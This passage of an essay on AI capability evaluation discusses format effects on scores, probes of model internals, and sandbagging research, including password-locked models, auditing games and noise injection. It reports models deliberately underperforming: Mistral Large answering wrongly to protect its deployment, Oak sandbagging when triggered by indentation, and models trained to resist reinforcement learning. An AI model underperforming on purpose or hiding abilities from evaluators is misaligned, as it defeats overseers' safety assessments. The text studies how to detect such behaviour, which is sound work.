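Now suppose the evaluator tries 20 formats and the model's guesses in each are independent of the others. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is about

25 + 1.87 × 4.33 ≈ 33%.

The table shows how this expected best score depends on the number of formats and questions.

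| Formats tried | 100 questions (%) | 1,000 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 33.1 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 35.9 | 28.4 |

A model that is guessing has about a 4.5% chance of scoring 33% or more on 100 questions in a single format chosen in advance. With 20 formats, the chance that it scores that high in at least one is about 60%. An evaluator who reports only the best format, with the usual error bar, will therefore often seem to have found an ability the model doesn't have.

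The worst score is misleading too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that when noisy scores are ranked, the lowest tend to be too low, just as the highest tend to be too high. In the guessing example, the worst of the 20 formats would average about 17%, so the best and worst would differ by about 16 points even though the format had no effect. On 14 real sets of results, they estimated that luck had raised the top model's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points.

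Chance raises the best score most when the formats' scores are independent. A model that answered A to everything would get the same score in all 20 formats, so trying more formats would not raise its best score. In practice, the formats share the same questions, and their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores were 0.5, the expected best score would be about 31%, instead of 33% with independent scores.

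Usually some formats are better than others, and the top score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose that a model gets about half of 100 questions right, so that chance moves each score by about five points, and that the formats' true scores also vary by about five points. The top-scoring of 20 formats would then score about 13 points above the average format, but only half of that advantage would be real.

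Testing the highest-scoring format again on new questions separates a format failure from a missing ability. That format was partly lucky with the questions used to choose it, and the luck does not carry over. A model that guessed on four-option questions and scored 33% with its best format would be expected to score 25% with the same format on a new set.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that using the same questions to pick a prompt and to report its score biases the result. The bias comes from the evaluator's choice of prompt, so some questions need to be held back even when the model's weights never change and it cannot have learned the answers.

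The bias can be large when the set of questions is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

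NAAIMES recommends dividing a test into three separate sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% of the questions for trying out prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. They work for a large test, but a 100-question test would leave about 25 questions for the final score, and a guessing model's score on 25 questions has a standard error of almost nine points.

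When questions are scarce, evaluators can split them repeatedly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, start with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions that were not used to create it. In each round, they use some of the questions to weight the prompts and the rest to score them, then they average the results across rounds. This uses every question, but never for both weighting and scoring in the same round.

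The final comparison should run both the old and the new form on the fresh questions. If the evaluator became suspicious because the old form did unusually badly, that first score was probably low partly by chance and will tend to rise on a retest even if the form stays the same.

Luck cannot explain the largest effects, like GPT-3.5's gain from commas in long sums. Small gains are much less certain, such as the three-point gain from showing models ARC puzzles as pictures while they looked for the rule.

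### Reading answers from inside a model

Researchers can also train probes on a model's internal activity to look for hidden abilities without changing the input, as Datta and colleagues did with letter counts. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what probes could read and what models answered.

They labelled each user request by whether it needs information from elsewhere, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything, as a booking would. For "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?", all three answers are no.

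The researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. The same models were right only 54% to 69% of the time when they were given the definitions and four examples and asked for the labels.

However, classifiers given only the text of the requests got 83% to 86% right, so much of the probes' success could come from telltale words. To check this, the group wrote 220 misleading requests. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title makes the question seem to need live data, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, the probes got 58% to 62% right and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. The models' internal activity did contain something beyond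 the obvious wording, but the probes were much less reliable than the main result suggests.

The probes also had an advantage in the comparison with the models' own answers, because they learned from 1,600 examples while the models saw four. The labels followed the researchers' conventions, such as counting "find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user means to book one, so some of the models' errors may come from misunderstanding those conventions. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might get the models to give the right labels. They also did not test whether the models use the information the probes found when choosing tools.

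Readable information is not the same as an ability. For example, the digits in 417 + 385 determine the total, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to add and produce 802 from the digits alone. The ability to add would then belong to the classifier. More generally, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes how much information is present from how easily it can be extracted.

Researchers usually keep probes simple for this reason, but even a simple probe can memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common control, in which researchers assign labels to words at random. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the model itself represents them.

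The model may also never use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that internal activity can include leftovers from earlier processing that later steps don't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the right value in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing it from the activity and checking whether the model's answers change.

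A model's internal activity sometimes adds little to what its outputs already show. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) built detectors for wrong answers given by a Qwen model and a Llama model, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding internal activity to the output information raised the scores by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a second task.

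When a probe finds the right answer in a model's internal activity, it is worth trying other forms of the task, but only the model's own success on one of them would show that the original result was a false negative. In the study by Choo and colleagues, the probe labelled 94% of requests correctly from Llama's internal activity, while Llama itself labelled 68% correctly when asked. If a different prompt got Llama to 94% on new requests, that would show that the original prompt had hidden an ability.

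## Format failures and deliberate underperformance

A model can also score below its ability on purpose. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, asked Mistral Large, an open model, to do its best on grade-school maths problems. Before each problem, the model read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right. In one wrong attempt, it wrote that "providing the correct answer might jeopardize my deployment".

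This is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Someone who saw only the 66.6% could explain it in three ways. Mistral Large might be unable to solve a third of the problems, the clutter of files and notes might have confused it, or it might have answered wrongly on purpose. The last two both count as false negatives under the definition given at the start, which is based only on scores and not on their causes.

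The cause of a low score still matters. The evaluator can fix a bad layout, but if the model was sandbagging, its low scores on other tests become doubtful too.

### Password-locked models

To study hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Including the password lets researchers measure the full ability that a test without it would miss.

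These models are designed to depend on the form of their input. The password contains no information about the answer, so adding it is in effect a re-encoding test that only people who know the password can run.

Even layout can trigger deliberate underperformance. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Oak, which did worse on hacking tasks when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, its score rose by about 13 percentage points. An evaluator who happened to try two spaces might reasonably have concluded that Oak had trouble parsing the usual layout.

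### What each explanation predicts

| Test | No ability | Bad input form | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode the task | Little change | Score rises | Little change, unless the new form looks less like a test or contains the trigger |
| Add worked examples | Little change | Score often rises | Score may rise if the examples override the underperformance |
| Fine-tune on a few correct answers | Small gain | Score rises as the model learns to use the form | Score rises, if the model also sandbags on the training questions |
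| Add or remove signs of a test, keeping the layout | No change | No change | Score changes, if the model sandbags when it recognises a test |

The first three tests can show that a model has more ability than its score suggested. Only the fourth can reliably distinguish a bad input form from sandbagging, and it is hard to carry out cleanly.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock models' ability to write code, solve maths problems, criticise faulty code and answer the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, then tried to recover each ability without the password. On the first three tasks, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

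Training on one area of maths also restored ability in the others, and training on either code or maths improved performance on the other, even when the two had different passwords. The results were similar when the lock depended on how questions and answers were formatted.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the example answers came from a weaker model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, often worked without any examples. But it did badly in maths when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that researchers could train models to resist reinforcement learning, although monitoring and added noise detected these models.

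A large gain from one or a few examples is good evidence of hidden ability, since so few examples can't teach a model to program, but it doesn't show what hid the ability. Ordinary further training also removed most of the effect of separators on the multiple-choice scores of Llama-3.2-3B, a model nobody suspected of sandbagging.

### The Elicitation Game and a later retest

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock. They used a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal activity, as well as its words, to differ when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models.

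*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested both kinds of lock on Mistral models. The table gives percentage accuracy without the password.

| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
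| Start the reply with a promise to answer correctly | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning of selected parts | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Five worked examples did far better than ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but far worse on the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because of too little training, since the main experiments used only four examples. An evaluator who tried only one method and saw no improvement could easily have missed the ability.

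Worked examples had equally inconsistent effects when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27.3% to 73.0%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3% to 15.6%. An evaluator therefore can't rule out sandbagging just because examples fail to raise a model's score.

The group's own method switches off certain attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. It picks heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model is sandbagging. This raised Mistral-24B's accuracy under the sandbagging instruction to 53.0%, compared with an average of 22.4% when the group switched off random heads. In models told to answer honestly, the method lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But it needs both a sandbagging condition and an honest one to compare,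 and an evaluator with an unexplained low score may not have an honest one.

### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could tell which models were sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to study them through their outputs and internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them. Its judgment of a model counted as correct if it put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that sandbagged, or at 50% or less for one that did not.

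| Model | What it really did | Estimated chance of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

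The investigators judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They wrongly accused all three innocent models at first and still accused two of them at the end. Three innocent models are too few to estimate a general false-positive rate, and the scoring rules probably encouraged the investigators to exaggerate their confidence. The other team had also given some models odd habits to mislead the investigators.

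In the first phase, the investigators relied mainly on changing the prompt. They expected worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, to help sandbagging models more than innocent ones. But apparently irrelevant prompts often helped innocent models at least as much, and Cedar gained less than Yew. This fits the evidence that harmless format changes can shift ordinary models' scores, so a jump in score after a new prompt is weak evidence of sandbagging.

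Fine-tuning was more useful. Training on a single correct example fully recovered Cedar's hidden performance. The investigators ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking task, and training it on other tasks didn't help. Later analysis found that training on a single correct example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a similar problem. If an evaluator splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, a model might deliberately underperform on only one of the test tasks, and the training would not correct that behavior. Fine-tuning can also fail when people's example answers use methods that don't suit the model.

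Even a gain from fine-tuning is an unreliable measure of how much a model was holding back. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by 35 points, but its trigger restored only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the lock. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions although it had not been hiding any ability. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training gave the best score, which would make any model's improvement look larger.

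### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no correct answers to train on. They add random numbers to a model's weights in gradually increasing amounts and repeat the test each time. An honest model should mostly get worse. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability, so the score may rise first. They measure this with an improvement ratio:

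improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

For Mistral Large, the ratio was about 1.5. Two noisy versions solved all 30 problems, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the developer's note.

The group also instructed smaller models to underperform, and noise helped them significantly more than it helped normally prompted models in all 17 combinations of model and test. The ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for the sandbagging models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the others. A simple classifier based on the ratio was 96.2% accurate on models not used to build it. That figure reflects both missed sandbaggers and models wrongly flagged as sandbagging, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate.

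The ratio also depends partly on luck. Each ratio uses the best of about 500 noisy runs, so even a model that isn't deliberately underperforming will usually appear to improve a little. The same would happen if an evaluator tried hundreds of prompt formats.

Noise also raised the scores of two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested, with ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. It worked much less well when Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak after the game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Noise sometimes improved the unlocked models too. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method can't distinguish sandbagging from innocent failures to bring out a model's ability. In the retest by Niyigaba and colleagues, noise left all the locked Mistral models below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

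Tice and colleagues compared their sandbagging models with models that were clearly asked for accurate answers. Comparing them with models that were trying to answer badly formatted questions would be more useful here, because noise might also break a habit caused by the format, such as always choosing the last option.

### Patterns in the wrong answers

Wrong answers can be evidence of sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from tests for people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to four-option questions should get about 25% right by guessing. A score far below that suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

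Some strong models score below chance when told to underperform. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability on four-option questions, and it got 1.2% right. Lack of ability can't plausibly explain that score, since random guessing would get about 25% right. An evaluator who sees such a score should first check the marking, because an answer key with its letters shifted by one could also produce it.

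Weaker models often just favour certain answer positions. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B answered E or F 58% of the time, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they lowered a Qwen model's score by training it on a weaker model's answers. At the most extreme setting, the Qwen model answered D in 97% of its new mistakes, while the weaker model spread its mistakes across the options. In a less extreme case, correcting for the preference for D raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%.

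The model had evidently kept much of its knowledge, but a preference for one answer letter doesn't prove sandbagging. A model can also give a default answer when it handles a question badly, as small Qwen models did when counting letters. Shuffling the options would reveal the preference but not its cause.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. They set their cut-off to flag 10% of ordinary models, and it caught at least 80% of cases where a model changed its behaviour on only some questions. They used a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, so the method may work differently on tests of ability. A model that underperforms evenly can look like an ordinary weaker model, and detecting it requires an earlier record of its ability. The method could also flag a model because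 of a format fault that affects only some questions, such as those with pictures.

When sandbagging is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose 2 of 100 low-scoring models are sandbagging, and a detector catches 80% of sandbaggers but also flags 10% of the other models. On average, it would flag 1.6 sandbaggers and 9.8 other models, so only about 14% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

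### When a new format hides the test

Changing a question's format can also change whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If an evaluator rewrites a multiple-choice question as a casual request and the score rises, the model may have found the request easier to read, or it may have stopped sandbagging because the question no longer looked like a test.

Small models, at least, seem to rely heavily on layout to recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, prompted models to classify whether a prompt was a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with around 12 billion, they made up about 60%. Rewording 200 prompts that models had confidently identified as tests changed the classification 48% of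 the time on average.

Models that seem to recognise tests may sometimes be recognising only their layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity to distinguish test questions from ordinary chat. When she rewrote ordinary requests in the style of test questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on examples in which layout and purpose varied separately, made that mistake only 7.2% of the time. The study did not measure whether recognising a test lowered a model's score.

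An evaluator can separate the two explanations by changing the layout and the signs of a test independently. Here are the scores one might expect if a model can reach 70% but got 30% on the first attempt:

| Version | If the layout is the problem | If the model sandbags on recognised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old layout, signs of a test | 30% | 30% |
| Old layout, no signs of a test | 30% | 70% |
| New layout, signs of a test | 70% | 30% |
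| New layout, no signs of a test | 70% | 70% |

If a tester changed the layout and removed the signs of a test at the same time, the score would rise from 30% to 70% whether the model had struggled with the format or underperformed deliberately. Real results may be harder to interpret, because the layout can itself be a sign of a test and a model may have both problems.

The experiment with Mistral Large came close to this design. The control version had a different note in the same place, warning that the model would not be deployed if it did badly. The maths problems were the same, so the layout is unlikely to explain the lower score with the original note.

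An experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is easiest to interpret when the evaluator already knows what the model can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model is given harmless data-analysis questions and told that developers will remove some of its abilities if it answers too many correctly. A drop in the score would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it did so on any particular test of dangerous abilities.

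Reading a model's reasoning can help detect deliberate underperformance, but a model that says it will underperform doesn't always score lower. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models wrote that they would sandbag and then produced correct code anyway.

### False accusations and false excuses

Yew shows how easily an evaluator can wrongly accuse a model of deliberate underperformance. It was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. The investigators expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. With Baobab, an automated tool treated nonsensical arithmetic and a score close to 50% as signs of deliberate underperformance. Garbled input could easily cause the same kinds of mistakes.

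Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging does not reliably show whether it is. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B on six, though three other models answered all 11 correctly.

The investigators made the opposite mistake with Cedar. It had learned to imitate a real weaker model closely, so its errors looked natural. After the first phase, they wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An evaluator who changed the indentation when testing Oak might have seen the score rise and recorded the formatting problem as solved, but Oak would still have underperformed with the usual layout.

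It makes sense to check for a format failure first, because the usual checks are easy to run and sandbagging is hard to prove. But if changing the format raises the score, that doesn't show why the original score was low. If the old layout lowers the score only when the prompt looks like a test, difficulty reading the layout is no longer a good explanation.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tasks being tested, whatever the cause of a low score. This can remove both accidental and deliberate underperformance, so it helps an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do. Fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model can be trusted on tasks for which nobody has good example answers.

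### How closely artificial locks resemble real sandbagging

Developers train a password-locked model to follow a simple rule. A model that began to sandbag on its own might instead underperform case by case, depending on what it believed about the test. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that such a model's hidden ability might also be harder to bring out, since they had trained their password-locked models to perform well with the password. In an experiment with very small models, removing locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data as removing locks added later.

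Artificial locks can also make detection harder than it would be in practice. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about when to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no plan for an investigator to find. Mistral Large, by contrast, wrote down its reasons. In a practice round, Taylor and colleagues found it easier to catch models trained on the outputs of a model that had been told to underperform, partly because some of the mistakes were obviously intentional.

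Mistral Large is closer to natural sandbagging, because nobody trained or told it to underperform. But the researchers wrote the note that gave it a reason to, and made sure it read the note before every problem. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to sandbagging that develops during a model's original training.

Taylor and colleagues describe their locked models as somewhere between models that evaluators have failed to prompt well and models that are consistently scheming. Oak, for instance, may simply have learned to respond differently to two kinds of indentation, without being aware that it was hiding anything. Experiments on such models are therefore good evidence about how to recover abilities that depend on the form of the input, but weaker evidence about a model that understands what a test is for and could change its behaviour in response to the evaluator's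 methods.

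## What a failed test can support in a safety case

A low score can come from a missing ability, a bad input form or deliberate underperformance, so a developer who offers the score as evidence of safety has to show that it came from a missing ability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The inability argument is the part based on the claim that the model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains that the model must be unable to do it even when nobody tries to stop it, so refusals and filters can't support the argument.

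Developers often make this argument without writing it out. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the usual reading of dangerous-capability tests as "If an AI fails, it's probably safe". A success is harder to interpret, because a real attacker would face many obstacles that the test leaves out. Inferring safety from failure is reasonable when the test is much easier than the attack, but it assumes that the model failed because it lacked the ability.

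### From failed tasks to a safe model

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how a developer can write the argument when the risk is hacking. The developer lists possible attackers, methods and targets, such as a non-expert who exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. It then chooses capture-the-flag challenges to stand in for these attacks, tests the model on them, and explains why the tests were good enough.

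Suppose the model fails every challenge. To conclude that users can't carry out the attacks with it, the developer needs all of these premises:

| Premise | How it could be false | Does it depend on input form? |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed these tasks | The marking program missed right answers | Yes, on the form of the reply |
| It would fail similar tasks in the same form | There were too few trials | No |
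| It would fail in every other form that users could supply | Another encoding, layout or record of earlier steps would help | Yes |
| It would fail with any tools, time and training that users could add | Users have better software | Partly, because a harness also builds the input |
| It was trying to succeed | The model was sandbagging | Partly, because a layout can trigger sandbagging |
| A model that fails these tasks can't do the real thing | The real task doesn't need the tested skill, or comes in an easier form | Yes |
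| The tasks cover every way that users could cause this harm | The developer overlooked a threat | No |
| All of this will stay true while the model is in use | Someone publishes a better method | Yes |

It is easy to overlook the premise that a model that fails a stand-in task would also fail the real one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that evaluators can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. A model might do badly on that test because of how the options are laid out and still give good advice in an ordinary conversation, which is how a real user would ask.

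The AI Security Institute's template also lets developers concentrate on the easiest attacks, on the grounds that a model that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. This reasoning can fail because an attack that looks easy to a person may reach the model in a form it handles badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had already solved open problems in mathematics when it scored 13.3% on games that ordinary people can finish.

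A few inability arguments need no tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose design shows that it can't process audio. But a user could transcribe a recording and give GPT-2 the text, so even this argument rules out a form of input rather than a task.

### Attackers and unexpected inputs

Human-bounding elicitation, one of two kinds that Redwood Research distinguishes, estimates an upper limit on how much danger people could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building software around it. A red team of testers plays the attackers, and the limit is sound if the team is more capable than the real attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the likely lone-wolf terrorists and have more skill.

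For a failed test to support a safety case, the red team has to try the input forms that attackers might find, though not every possible form. It should certainly try the ordinary ones, such as the settings of the company's own products. Even a large team can miss these. If the developer gives all 100 contractors a harness that deletes the model's earlier reasoning, they all work under a handicap that an attacker using the commercial product doesn't have.

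Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model might become if something in its everyday inputs triggers behaviour that the tests didn't show. For example, a software update could accidentally make the kind of indentation change that improved the model Oak's hacking.

A developer can't list every input a model will receive. Redwood's solution is to test a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the original, such as a copy fine-tuned to perform as well as possible on the dangerous task. If the substitute fails, the original should fail too.

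The choice of formats has to meet a stricter standard here, because the substitute must do as well as the original would with the input format that suits it best. Fine-tuning helps by teaching a model to use the format of the training examples. If the original can do a task only from pictures, and the developer trains and tests the substitute only on text, the substitute could fail even though the original would succeed when a user uploaded an image. The developer therefore needs to train and test the substitute on each kind of input that the original will receive in use.

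Redwood lists sandbagging, aversion to harm and the habit of imitating people as reasons a model might underperform. A developer could add trouble with the form of the input. Redwood argues that general training in helpfulness removes most underperformance that also shows up during that training, but may miss underperformance confined to a few tasks. By the same reasoning, this training would probably fix trouble with a common chat layout, but could leave trouble with an unusual file format for protein structures, because few of the training tasks would contain one.

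### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model fails 300 independent trials of a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, provided the trials are independent. If the evaluator ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the model always did the same thing on the same task, there were only 30 independent trials, and the exact upper bound is 9.5%.

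A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts can also still do the task. An attacker who can make 300 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the forms tested. Suppose that, after the 300 failures, there is still a 10% chance that those forms hide an ability, and that the model would succeed 30% of the time if someone presented the task well. Its expected success rate is then at least

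0.10 × 30% = 3%,

three times the upper bound from the trials. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often this happens with dangerous tasks.

Running more trials with the same input forms barely helps. The last column of this table adds the 3% to 0.9 times the upper bound from the trials, because that bound applies only to the other 90% of cases.

| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound in the tested forms | Cautious estimate for a well-presented task |
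|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3.0% |

An average of 3% is also misleading about the danger, because in this example the model either has almost no ability or succeeds nearly a third of the time. If it succeeds nearly a third of the time, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success.

Failures can even make a hidden ability more likely than it seemed before the test. For example, an evaluator might start out thinking the ability has a 60% chance of being absent, a 30% chance of being present and visible in the tests, and a 10% chance of being present but hidden. Three hundred failures practically rule out a visible ability. The other two possibilities started with a combined chance of 70%, so the chance of a hidden ability rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%. The test was still useful, because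 the total chance that the model has the ability fell from 40% to 14%. But repeating the test can't reduce the remaining risk, because all of it comes from the form of the input.

A few trials in a different form can lower the estimated chance of a hidden ability. In the earlier example, that chance was 10%. If a new form had a four in five chance of revealing the ability, twenty failures in that form would lower the chance of a hidden ability to about 2.2% and the expected success rate to about 0.7%. If the new form were so similar to the old one that it had only a one in five chance of revealing the ability, the expected success rate would still be about 2.4%. Replacing a picture with text is therefore probably much more informative than swapping one separator for another.

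### A statistical test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) works out when failures justify concluding that a model's success rate is below a chosen threshold. It uses a one-sided hypothesis test, which checks whether k successes in n independent trials are few enough to reject the possibility that the rate is at or above the threshold.

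To show that a model's success rate is below a threshold of 1%, with the usual 5% risk of error, an exact test needs 299 trials without a success. If one trial succeeds, the test needs 473 trials in total. Testing for ten dangerous capabilities creates ten chances of false reassurance, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten and so requires 528 trials without a success for each capability.

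They also give a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the results along the way and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. For example, an evaluator who saw 50 failures and no successes could conclude only that the success rate was below about 6%.

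These tests account for chance in the trials but not for a badly chosen input form. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi call p the model's true capability rate, but if every trial uses the same form, p is only the success rate in that form. A model that always fails because its harness deletes the history would pass their test for absence of the capability, however many trials were run.

Evaluators can reduce the chance of missing an ability by spreading the same 300 trials over different forms. Suppose they run 15 trials in each of 20 forms, and the model would succeed 30% of the time in one of them. The chance of missing the ability is then 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%. If they ran all 300 trials in a form in which the model always fails, they would miss it.

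Testing several input forms gives a less precise result for each one, since 15 failures in a form only put an upper bound of 18% on the success rate. This seems worthwhile for a dangerous capability, because format effects can be very large. However, a success in any one form would need a retest on new tasks.

### Whether developers can justify the claim

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing them. For an existing model, they name three assumptions: that the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones, and that the evaluators have adequately brought out the model's abilities. For high-risk systems, they argue that development should stop if the justification isn't good enough.

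The proposal would help expose assumptions about input form even if it gave no one the power to stop development. A developer might have to state, for instance, that it gave the model every laboratory problem as text and assumed that images wouldn't raise its score. Outside experts, who might otherwise not notice the assumption, could then challenge it or test it in an afternoon.

Some researchers doubt that developers can justify an upper limit on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests establish only lower bounds. They add that a model might learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so failing at every component of a task doesn't rule out success at the whole. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), David Duvenaud presented tests that he had helped to develop at Anthropic. The goal was to show that a model wouldn't be dangerous under a wide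 variety of conditions, which he called "a really hard claim to support". *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, treats a test's result as only an estimate of a lower bound.

Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Redwood limits the claim to particular models in a particular deployment. It also accepts that a developer probably can't find a red team to match the entire machine-learning research community.

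Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Many attackers have limited skill, time and money. Evaluators can also have advantages over them, such as being able to fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service.

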